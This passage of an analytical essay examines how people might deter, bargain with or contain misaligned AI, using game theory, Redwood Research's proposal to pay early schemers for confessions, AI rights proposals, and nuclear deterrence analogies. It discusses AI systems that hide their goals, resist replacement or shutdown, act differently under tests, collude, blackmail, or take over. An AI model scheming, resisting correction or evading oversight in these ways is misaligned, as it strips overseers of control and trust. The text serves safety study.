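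This would change the bottom-right cell of the payoff table. Judged by her original goals, Alice would lose nothing, rather than 50, in a collision between two committed sides. She would still lose 10 whenever she gave in, and Baumann acknowledges that the method doesn't prevent extortion.

The details are hard to get right. If Alice chose preventing murder as her new goal, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. If spheres were much easier to threaten than her life, she would attract more threats. If they were much harder to threaten, people who profit from threats might punish her for the change by targeting what she originally cared about. Bob also has to believe that she has changed. Once she has, she would rather keep it quiet, so Baumann suggests that she announce the change before making it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he adds that the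 two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

Yudkowsky, who came up with a similar idea independently, objected that it undermines itself. After the change, Alice cares about spheres, so she has a reason to repeat the trick with another goal. Baumann thinks she could prevent this by committing to keep her new goals, though he admits that this may not be satisfactory.

Baumann expects surrogate goals to be more practical for AI systems than for people. A hostile system might threaten to kill people in order to extort something from an AI that works on their behalf, and a surrogate goal could redirect the threat away from those people. Researchers have already tried to make agents based on language models treat a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat to spend the same money on harming the agent's owner. If a system that people wanted to deter also had a surrogate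 goal, they could threaten it without planning any real destruction. But a developer who could reliably install such a goal could probably have given the system safer goals in the first place.

### Whether real systems would refuse

A resolve to ignore threats protects a system only if the threatener knows about it. Developers are well placed to check, because they can threaten copies of a model and see how they respond. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI systems will frequently be predicted in this way, since programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. But a system that recognized the test would have a reason to refuse to give in, because defying a fake threat would do it no harm and might discourage real ones. Tests could therefore exaggerate how often it would refuse if the threat were real.

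A trained model may not follow any decision theory consistently. Developers train today's language models on text and feedback and don't build in a rule for choosing actions, so a model that can explain why it should refuse blackmail may still give in. The models in Payne's wargames never made a concession, but the rules rewarded escalation, so this is only weak evidence that they refused threats on principle. Under the payoffs in the table, a model that refused only one threat in five would still be worth threatening.

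A system that refuses to give in to threats also does badly against people who will not withdraw them. With the usual figures of 60 for the expected gain and 180 for the expected penalty, a policy of attacking regardless has an expected value of 60 − 180*c*, where *c* is the chance that people keep the penalty in place even though they know the system will ignore it. This value is negative when *c* is above one third, so a system that expected people to be that stubborn would do better to let itself be deterred, whichever decision theory it followed.

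## Threats combined with offers

The case for trying to deter an AI system rests on its self-interest. A system that wants something has a reason to avoid any attack that would leave it with less of what it wants, even if it cares nothing for people. People can therefore restrain it by making peace better for it as well as by making an attack worse for it. They need to make peace at least somewhat attractive, because an actor that expects to be destroyed whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

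### What an offer adds

No threat can deter a system that expects to gain 60 from an attack (*s·G*) and has nothing to lose (*L* = 0), but the system will refrain once *N*, the value of not acting, exceeds 60. Smaller offers work in combination with threats if the system has something to lose. With the same expected gain, a loss of about 22 is enough to deter a system that values peace at 40 and puts the chance of punishment at 0.9, compared with about 67 if it places no value on peace. The offer helps only if attacking would forfeit it, because a benefit the system could keep after an attack gives it no added reason to refrain.

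Offers also have an advantage over threats when the system is very capable. When people can punish only failed attacks, an offer worth 40 raises the system's threshold for attacking, with the usual figures, from a 67 percent chance of success to 80 percent. An offer worth 100 raises it to 100 percent, which heavier penalties alone can't do. However, *G* might be control of everything people own, and people can't match that by offering a share of it. They would have to offer something that peace would produce and an attack would destroy.

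The simplest assurance is a promise not to shut down or retrain a system that behaves well. In Saklakov's model, cooperation becomes more valuable as the risk of shutdown falls. But a system that is waiting for a better chance to attack also behaves well, so a developer that kept this promise would give up one of its main safeguards.

### Why each side might strike first

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who proposed shutdown-seeking AI, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law gives AI systems no such assurance. They consider systems that reason strategically, have goals that conflict with ours and are moderately powerful, meaning they have some chance of defeating or escaping people but would take a serious risk by trying.

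The law treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company has a reason to replace even a partly misaligned system, since one whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The system has a reason to resist, because it could no longer pursue its goals once replaced. If it resisted, governments would side with the company, so the system has to treat people in general as its opponents.

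Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is people's. An attack by people can mean shutdown, retraining or total control.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Like the race between two states, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get by leaving each other alone. Salib and Goldstein think threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects people to disable it if they can, and a lesser penalty would add little to that threat.

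The conclusion depends on the assumed payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Promises to leave a system alone

A legislature could forbid companies to delete an AI system or change its goals without its consent. Companies could still make the system work for them nearly all the time, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under such a law gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and people continue to exploit it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000.

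This peace is fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 in the original game, so an obedient AI and the people exploiting it have 3,999 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Together they need more than 4,000, so no division gives both sides enough, but a total slightly above 4,000 would.

The AI might also doubt that people would keep such a law, because they give something up whenever they treat it better. The doubt grows if the AI is becoming more capable, because it can work out that people who expect it to overtake them have a reason to attack while they are still ahead. Political scientists call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

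A contract in which both sides agree not to fight has a more basic flaw. If the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it, and there might be no people left to bring a case.

### Repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. At present, the customer could take the vaccine and refuse to pay, or the AI's owner could confiscate the payment. A single sale is small enough for a court to handle, so both sides could rely on the contract if courts enforced it.

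In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, and trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which makes peace the better choice.

They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required. That is too optimistic, because if the AI values each exchange 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300 to it. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per exchange. This condition is easier to meet if trade is frequent. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer peace.

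Mistrust has the same effect as impatience. If the AI thinks that after each exchange there is a 0.1 percent chance people will end the arrangement for good, the series of exchanges is worth about 3,000 to it and it attacks. Peace also depends on trade having no known end. An AI that knew which exchange would be the last would have a reason to attack just before it, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to attack earlier.

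Even when trade is worth more than an attack, war remains possible, because each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to do the same. At 10,000, a one in six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to be dangerous. People would be giving up profits they could have kept, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

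The AI would need some other rights to make its contracts worth anything. Without property rights, anyone could take what it earned. Without the right to sue over deliberate damage, people could extract good terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would not grant rights to privacy, to unsupervised self-improvement or to unlimited copying, because these could help an AI become dangerous unnoticed. They take no firm position on political rights.

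These rights would also make threats more effective. A court could fine an AI that owned property or ban it from certain kinds of business, and could fit the penalty to the offense. A system with long-term goals can lose its computing power even if it doesn't legally own any, so Salib and Goldstein overstate the case when they say that AI systems without rights have nothing to lose. But such a system has more to lose if it expects to keep that computing power by behaving well.

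There is some evidence that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the mechanism plausible, but the groups involved could not easily do without each other or wipe each other out. Heavy trade between the countries that fought the First World War also did not prevent it.

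### Taking less now to take more later

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson asks what would restrain a system that people could no longer punish. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy or steal it. If people can punish theft and would lose less by doing so than by tolerating it, the system buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's advantages from the scenario one at a time.

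He first supposes that several superintelligences each control a territory and that people can move their production between them. If the local system steals everything, people leave, and it gets less zinc from then on. A patient system therefore takes only part of what people make, so that they stay. The argument fails if the systems collude, or if people would fare no better under another one.

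Next he removes the rivals. People are trapped, but the system still has a reason to leave them enough to keep working. The economist Mancur Olson used the same reasoning to explain why a secure autocrat taxes his subjects instead of plundering them, since he has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in what they produce. Let *A* be the value of taking everything now, *B* the value of a moderate tax in each period, and *C* what the system would get in each later period after taking everything. If *d* is the value it places on a gain one period away, as a fraction of the same gain today, it taxes when

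*d*·(*A* − *C*) ≥ *A* − *B*

The left side is the discounted drop in output that follows a grab, and the right side is the extra gain from grabbing today. With invented figures of 100 for *A*, 50 for *B* and 20 for *C*, the system taxes if *d* is at least 0.625. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might also commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more.

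Thompson's last case is a system that will meet people only once, and so has no interest in their future output. People can respond by producing barely enough to live on. The system can't steal zinc that nobody has made, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If buying zinc is worth 50 to the system and ignoring people is worth 30, it pays in advance as long as it values the later delivery at 60 percent or more of an immediate one. People then deliver, because the system would otherwise take what little they had. The strategy also requires people to cooperate, since anyone who produced a surplus would give the system something to steal.

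Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is shortsighted. But his standard for avoiding the worst is low. He answers the concern that the system would enslave people by saying that a patient owner would still feed, educate and care for them if that increased output. Most people would call permanent enslavement a catastrophe. The taxing system also isn't really deterred, because nobody has threatened it. It has already taken control and is managing people as an asset.

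### When people have nothing to sell

Both arguments depend on human work remaining valuable to a system that may be better at everything. The standard economic reason to think it could is comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it because the half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI with the goal of finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if its robots could do the job better, so that it could use all its computing power for the search.

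This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of advanced chips, hiring people makes sense, because people can live without advanced chips. If it is short of energy, it would do better to take the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark." They think a more capable AI might escape this conflict, for instance by building fusion reactors, though it might also build cheaper robots.

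Comparative advantage shows that trade can produce gains, but not that the gains will be large. If each exchange were worth 0.1 to the AI instead of 3, the AI would need 50,000 exchanges to match the 5,000 it would get from an attack, even without discounting. The AI could also replace people instead of trading with them. Suppose that in Thompson's example the AI, after taking everything, could use the land and machines to get 60 per period without human help. *C* would then be larger than *B*, and the condition for taxing would require *d* to be at least 1.25, which is impossible because *d* can't exceed 1. A more patient AI would be no safer, since it would gain more from replacing people.

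Thompson discusses a self-sufficient system that harms people as a side effect of its work, for example through pollution, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could offer the system if it needed nothing from them.

### Paying early systems to come forward

A more modest proposal is to make deals with misaligned systems while they are still weak. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider paying schemers (AIs that secretly work against their developers) to admit that they are misaligned and to cooperate. Their example is an AI company in March 2028 that has automated all its software engineering and is about to build a stronger model. Its safety team can't tell whether the current model is scheming. If it is, a deal might help the team prevent a takeover by a later model.

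Shlegeris, posting as Buck (2025) in *Linkpost*, says that an AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse an offer. An early schemer might accept one because it has little chance of winning a fight, and if it waits, its developer may replace it with a model that has different goals.

Suppose a schemer that keeps hiding has a 10 percent chance of eventually getting something worth 100 to it, so hiding is worth 10. Its developer offers it something worth 40 to confess. If the schemer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will honor the offer, the offer is worth 20 and the schemer confesses. If it thinks the chance is 20 percent, the offer is worth 8 and it keeps hiding.

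The schemer has good reasons to doubt the offer. Developers often test models with invented scenarios, and in Anthropic's blackmail experiment some models didn't believe the company emails about their replacement. Even a sincere developer could go bankrupt or change management before it kept its promise, and the AI would have no right to sue. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors deals that people can complete soon, in a way the AI can verify, over attempts to make long-term promises more believable. A developer might, for example, let the model use some computing power for its own purposes before asking it to reveal anything. The model could still stay silent, but the developer would have lost little.

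Confessing is risky for the AI because it gives the developer a reason to retrain it. A reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that the developer compensate the model for this risk. The reader also suggests giving the model a demonstrably private place to think about the offer, since it might otherwise worry that even considering the deal would expose it.

Rewarding confessions could also encourage false ones. A harmless model might claim to be misaligned to get the payment, so the developer would have to pay only for disclosures it could check, such as a hidden flaw in its software. Paying a system not to attack is more troubling because it rewards the system for seeming dangerous, much as paying a blackmailer encourages more blackmail.

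### Payments that make an attack easier

The resources most useful to an AI system may also make it more dangerous. In the earlier example, where people can punish only a failed takeover, the threat alone deters a system with a 60 percent chance of success. Suppose people grant it resources that make peace worth 40, but it uses them to raise its chance of success to 90 percent. An attack is now worth 70, so the system attacks despite the threat that deterred it before.

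Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously but think rights would reduce the risk overall. A weak system would stay under control with or without rights, and an overwhelmingly powerful one would ignore them. They expect a system between these extremes to attack as soon as it has a good opportunity if it lacks rights, so at worst rights would delay the conflict, though they concede that the later conflict could be more destructive. Their argument is persuasive if war is otherwise almost certain, as it is in their model, but much weaker if existing threats restrain the system.

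The proposed rights would come with duties. An AI could lose its property for improving itself without human oversight, buying weapons or seeking political influence, and it might have to keep records of how it used its computing power. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might do no harm at first. People could also prepare to cripple advanced chip production if an AI took over, which might hurt the AI much more than it hurt them. Such measures would help only while people could detect violations and carry out the penalties.

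### Offering something it wants

An offer has to appeal to the system, and people may not know what it wants. Trade partly avoids this problem because an AI with money can choose what to buy. Money and computing power are useful for nearly any long-term goal, but for the same reason they are useful for an attack. An offer suited to the system's particular goal could be safer. For example, people could offer to protect the beach where Bostrom's imaginary AI counts grains of sand, and this protection would not help it seize anything. But they would need to know that it cared about the sand, and if they asked, it might name something more useful for an attack.

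How much people must offer a system to satisfy it depends on how much it values additional resources. If it values every additional bit of the world's resources equally and has a 60 percent chance of seizing them all at no risk to itself, it will refuse any offer of less than 60 percent. If it gets 90 percent of the satisfaction it could ever have from one large data center, it will prefer an offer of that data center to the same attack. The comment on the Redwood Research proposal makes this point about systems whose wants level off, and calls them "super cheap" to buy off compared with the resources at stake. An offer would not work on a system whose goal was to remove people from power, because people could not grant that and still be safe.

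## Preparing for a hostile AI that does not yet exist

Nobody can threaten or bargain with an AI system that does not yet exist, but if a dangerous one could appear suddenly, people may want to prepare in advance. One idea is to keep powerful AI in reserve to respond to a hostile system, as states keep nuclear warheads. One objection is that nuclear planners knew whom they faced and built their arsenals accordingly, whereas nobody can say what a hypothetical AI would want, where it would run or what it could do.

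### How planners sized Cold War arsenals

Robert McNamara said in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence* that his guiding principle as US secretary of defense was that the country needed an "assured-destruction capability", his term for the ability to do unacceptable damage in a second strike.

Planners had to quantify "unacceptable" damage. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period draws on a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon office that did the analysis. Defense officials decided that destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough. The office estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Another hundred would raise those figures only to 21 and 72 percent, and further warheads would add less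 and less. The calculation therefore gave planners both a minimum and a reason to stop building.

The actual force was much larger because many weapons might not survive a Soviet attack. McNamara said 400 weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Those forces could lose four-fifths of their weapons and still deliver 400. He justified the margin by saying planners had to assume a "worst plausible case".

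Knowing the opponent helped McNamara decide which threats were plausible. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he tested American forces against the Soviet threat he expected and then against a worse one, which combined heavy missile defenses with accurate multiple-warhead missiles. Building those worse forces would have cost the Soviet Union about $30 billion over five years and raised its spending on strategic forces by roughly 40 percent. He did not plan for anything more extreme because Soviet technology and the cost made it very unlikely. He also priced extra precautions, such as ten more missile submarines, and decided he did not yet need to commit to any of them.

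The numbers were less scientific than they look. A Pentagon memo in the National Security Archive says the question of how much destruction would deter "cannot be answered precisely", then suggests 55 million deaths and the loss of more than two-thirds of industry. According to records published by the US State Department, an official criticized a Pentagon paper on missile numbers in 1963 and predicted that Enthoven would respond by changing the rationale "without changing the figures". Even so, the officials were arguing about a real country whose cities and factories they could count.

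### Sizing a reserve without a target list

A planner sizing an AI reserve could not start from a list of targets the opponent values. The best substitute is probably computing power, because a hostile AI would need it whatever its aims were. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to make a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. An estimate of how many chips a hostile system could get might therefore suggest how large the reserve should be.

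Suppose planners think there is a 70 percent chance that the system would control 1 percent of the world's AI chips, a 25 percent chance that it would control 10 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it would control 40 percent. If the reserve needs twice as many chips as its opponent, a reserve with 20 percent of the world's chips would have a 95 percent chance of being large enough. If the system controlled 40 percent, the reserve would need 80 percent, but only 60 percent would be left.

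McNamara could dismiss threats that would have cost the Soviet Union too much. An AI system that hijacked its computers would not have to pay for them, so planners could not rule out the worst case as too expensive. The example also depends on the assumption that having twice the chips is enough to win, but a hostile system with better methods might win with fewer.

### Threatening a future system

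Soviet leaders could read McNamara's warning of retaliation. Future AI systems may be able to read today's warnings, because developers train models on large amounts of public text. If a government published a policy now, a model that does not yet exist might learn about it before it had a chance to attack.

The government also would not need to know which system it was addressing. A criminal law applies even to people born after it was passed. The government could similarly announce a policy of shutting down any AI that copies itself to outside computers without permission.

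It would be much harder to make a future model believe the threat. Its training text would also include novels about wars against machines, so it might mistake the policy for fiction or for one of its developers' tests. The officials who issued the threat might have left office by then. Generous and colleagues warn that publishing detailed plans would also help a hostile system prepare. If stories about well-behaved AIs made Claude less likely to blackmail people, a large body of text that treats AI as an enemy might make later models more hostile.

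Legislators can write laws for future generations because they know roughly what people value. They can expect most people born in 50 years to dislike prison, but they can't be as confident that a future AI will mind being shut down.

### Warheads kept for unknown threats

However, nuclear stockpiles do not always face a known enemy. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that the US military has about 3,700 warheads, with about 1,770 deployed and the other 1,930 in storage. A Russian summary of their work, Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), describes the stored warheads as insurance against technical or geopolitical surprises. A technical surprise might be a fault in one of the deployed types, which would not involve an enemy.

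Until 2022, the American government listed "hedging against an uncertain future" as a formal role of nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review*. Russia Matters traces the role to the 2018 review, but The Washington Times (2022) found the phrase in three earlier reviews as well. Russia Matters adds that the government departments responsible for the weapons still provide such a hedge in practice. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, wants an arsenal that can hedge against threats that have not yet appeared and remain credible until at least 2080.

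Britain went further by renewing its whole arsenal without a current enemy. The UK Government's *The Future of the United Kingdom's Nuclear Deterrent* (2006) acknowledged that no state had both the intent to threaten Britain's vital interests and the nuclear weapons to do so. Britain normally had one armed submarine on patrol, at several days' notice to fire, and did not aim its missiles at any country. The government still proposed to spend £15 billion to £20 billion on new submarines, as insurance against threats that might emerge between 2020 and 2050.

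Ministers also considered giving up the active force and keeping only the ability to rebuild it. They rejected this because rebuilding would probably take longer than any warning they could expect, and because rebuilding during a crisis could look like escalation. They expected even replacing the existing submarines to take about 17 years. This reasoning is a fairly good argument for an AI reserve. If a hostile system could become dangerous within months, people would have to start building a defense before it appeared.

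The Federation of American Scientists complained that the British government had failed to identify "a specific, urgent mission" for its nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, said the debate was essentially about whether to keep them as an "insurance policy".

The British example shows that a country can maintain a deterrent without knowing whom it will need to deter. But each of the dangers that ministers described involved a government: a major nuclear power that turned hostile, a new nuclear state, or a state that helped terrorists get a bomb. Britain knew that any such government would have cities to lose and leaders who could understand a threat. People preparing for a hostile AI don't have comparable knowledge of their adversary.

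### Nuclear weapons against asteroids

The United States has also kept parts of nuclear weapons for possible use against asteroids rather than an enemy. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 2014 that the agency in charge of American warheads had planned to take apart surplus uranium components from one type of warhead, but kept them while senior officials evaluated their use in "planetary defense against earthbound asteroids". The agency kept other components for other reasons, such as reuse in refurbished warheads.

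A warhead kept for this purpose is a defense but not a deterrent. An explosion might destroy an asteroid or push it off course, but a threat would have no effect, because an asteroid makes no choices. The inequality therefore does not apply. People also would not need to announce that they have the warhead, as they would with a deterrent.

An AI reserve could serve as a defense, a deterrent, or both. If it could find and delete a hostile system's copies, it would be useful even against a system that wanted nothing people could threaten. If the hostile system also knew about the reserve and expected to lose, it might decide not to attack, which would be deterrence by denial. Supporters of a reserve therefore need to show only that it would probably win and that keeping it would not create a worse danger, not that anyone could deter a hypothetical AI.

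Comparing a hostile AI to an asteroid makes preparation seem easier than it is. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit and estimate its mass, so engineers can work out roughly how large an explosion they need. A hostile AI, unlike an asteroid, might take control of the weapon meant to stop it, study the plan for using it, or change its own behavior to evade it.

### Using AI to stop AI

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that more capable, well-behaved AI systems would take down a badly behaved one, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. The argument has some merit because defenders would have far more computing power than an escaped AI. Vermeer's "hunter/killer" programs would have the same advantage. But the argument depends on the defensive systems being reliable and at least as capable as the hostile one, and on defenders being able to respond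 before the damage is irreversible.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the probability was too high.

This system would be the most like a warhead of the AI systems that people might hold in reserve, because it would have no aims. But it could check only the systems that developers connected to it, so it would be more useful for preventing an escape than for defeating a system that had already escaped. The limit on the risk of each action would also have to be very strict. If each action carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster and the risks were independent, a system that took 100,000 actions would have about a 63 percent chance of causing at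 least one disaster.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that broad access to AI would help defenders enough, because attackers often have the advantage. An engineered virus can spread much faster than researchers can develop a cure. Operators of power and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unfixed for years, because the equipment has to run without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one flaw. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

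They write mainly about people who misuse AI, but the same difficulties would arise if the attacker were an AI. A reserve that found every flaw in a water plant's software within an hour would not help much if the plant took two years to install the repairs. The reserve would be more useful if operators had already replaced the oldest equipment.

### A reserve with aims of its own

Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, points out that the Cold War's models of conflict all described people using a technology that made no decisions itself. He thinks these models break down when "AI models themselves become players". Unlike a warhead, a reserve AI could decide to attack its owner, and one capable enough to defeat a hostile system would also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe if its developers had got its goals wrong.

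The reserve system might also go wrong for the same reasons as the system it was meant to stop. Suppose any advanced system has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. If the two systems' flaws are independent, the chance that both are misaligned is 0.25 percent. But if similar training methods make the reserve misaligned in half the cases where the other system is, that chance rises to 2.5 percent. Having a different team build the reserve with different methods would help, though each additional system could itself turn out to be hostile.

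People could keep the reserve switched off until they needed it. It could not attack anyone while switched off, but they would have to decide during an emergency whether to trust it, with little experience of how it behaved. It would also become outdated quickly. The British government expected its warhead design to last into the 2020s, whereas an AI model that is among the best today may be no match for one built two years later. To keep the reserve effective, people would have to constantly replace it with systems close to the most powerful that anyone could build.

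Each replacement would also be worth stealing, and the theft might go unnoticed because copying a model, unlike stealing a warhead, leaves the original in place. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A country whose secret reserve was stolen might therefore end up supplying the hostile system it feared.

Rivals would also have trouble telling a defensive reserve from a bid for dominance. If they responded by building their own, the race could make all the developers less careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a 10 percent or higher risk of losing control, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. A reserve shared among several countries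 might cause less alarm, but those countries would have to agree on who could switch it on.

### Limiting what a hostile system can do

Hendrycks and colleagues propose threats of sabotage only between rival states. For terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they consider less predictable, they recommend limiting capabilities. Their reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to an AI that does not yet exist, because limiting its capabilities doesn't require knowing its goals.

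They propose three kinds of limit: keeping track of advanced chips, protecting the files that make up powerful models, and building safeguards into the models themselves. Some of the controls on chips would be in the chips' own software:

- A chip could measure how long signals take to arrive from several known places, which would locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut down if it was in the wrong country.
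- It could require regular permission to keep running, much as an owner can disable a stolen iPhone remotely.
- It could connect only to approved chips, so that nobody could secretly assemble a large number of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed these controls with smugglers in mind and say they would not provide perfect security. Against an escaped AI, the requirement for regular permission might be the most useful, because people could withdraw permission without first finding the system. But a system hidden inside a legitimate data center would be using chips that already had permission. Such limits assume that dangerous AI will still need many advanced chips, that the hostile system can't defeat the controls, and that nearly every country with such chips will cooperate.

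Nuclear history suggests that limits on capabilities can slow the spread of a technology without stopping it. In 2006 the British government noted that fewer states had nuclear weapons than some people had expected when the Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and that South Africa and Libya had given up their programs. But the number had continued to grow, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states. A few extra nuclear states have not led to a nuclear war, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might cause a catastrophe.

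### Deterring terrorists by denial

Governments already prepare for attackers who may not fear punishment. British ministers said in 2006 that their nuclear weapons were not designed to deter terrorists, though the weapons might deter a state from helping them. Threatening to kill a suicide bomber has little effect because he already expects to die. But he may still care whether the attack works, so guards and barriers that make failure likely can discourage him.

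Limiting what attackers are able to do can reduce harm even when threats don't deter them. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. No threat stopped the cult, but it might have killed many more people if it had been better at making weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize how much the group did with limited expertise and expect that similar groups could do far more damage with AI's help.

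Denial discourages terrorists partly because they lose a lot when an attack fails. A group that loses its bomb maker in a failed attack may not be able to try again, and attackers usually need money, hiding places and recruits. A hostile AI might be able to make many attempts at once, each using few resources. If defenses stop 95 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, a group that tries five times has about a 23 percent chance of getting through at least once, but a system that tries 100 times has a chance of more than 99 percent.

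Defenses against AI would therefore have to make attempts likely to fail and also make the AI lose something by trying. For example, if every attempt helped defenders locate the system and take away some of its computers, it would have a reason to try less often. Deterrence by denial also depends on the attacker knowing about the defenses and judging them correctly. Terrorists who find one target well guarded sometimes choose another, so protecting banks but not hospitals might only lead a hostile system to attack hospitals instead.

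### How governments control armies

Governments face a related problem with their own armies. A country needs an army strong enough to defeat its enemies, but an army that strong could also overthrow the government. In *Armed Servants*, the political scientist Peter Feaver treats this as a problem of delegation, in which officers' obedience depends partly on whether they expect civilians to detect and punish disobedience. Developers face a similar problem with an AI system, because the abilities that make it useful would also make it dangerous if it turned against them.

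Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones, divide command among rivals and make it hard for units to communicate. These measures make the army less effective in a war, but a ruler may accept that to reduce the risk of a coup. Developers similarly accept a less useful system when they restrict its access to the internet or run its instances separately.

Civilian control of the military is a helpful comparison because it is continuing work. Governments can never stop watching their generals, and developers would have to check each new model even if earlier ones had behaved well. The comparison also doesn't require anyone to imagine the enemy in advance, because people have built the system they need to watch and can examine it.

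Armies are easier to control in some ways, though. Officers have careers, families and lives to lose, and anyone who plans a coup has to recruit others who might report it. Copies of an AI model may need much less persuading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to work alone but found a way to cooperate. The comparison with armies assumes that overseers can detect such cooperation and will accept less capable systems in return for more control.

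Competition makes that sacrifice harder to accept. A ruler who is losing a war may have to give capable generals more freedom, even if he doesn't trust them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar pressure on companies and armed forces that use AI, since those that insist on human decisions may fall behind those that don't. Handing each decision to AI might save time or money and seem sensible at the time, but handing over many could leave people unable to take back control.
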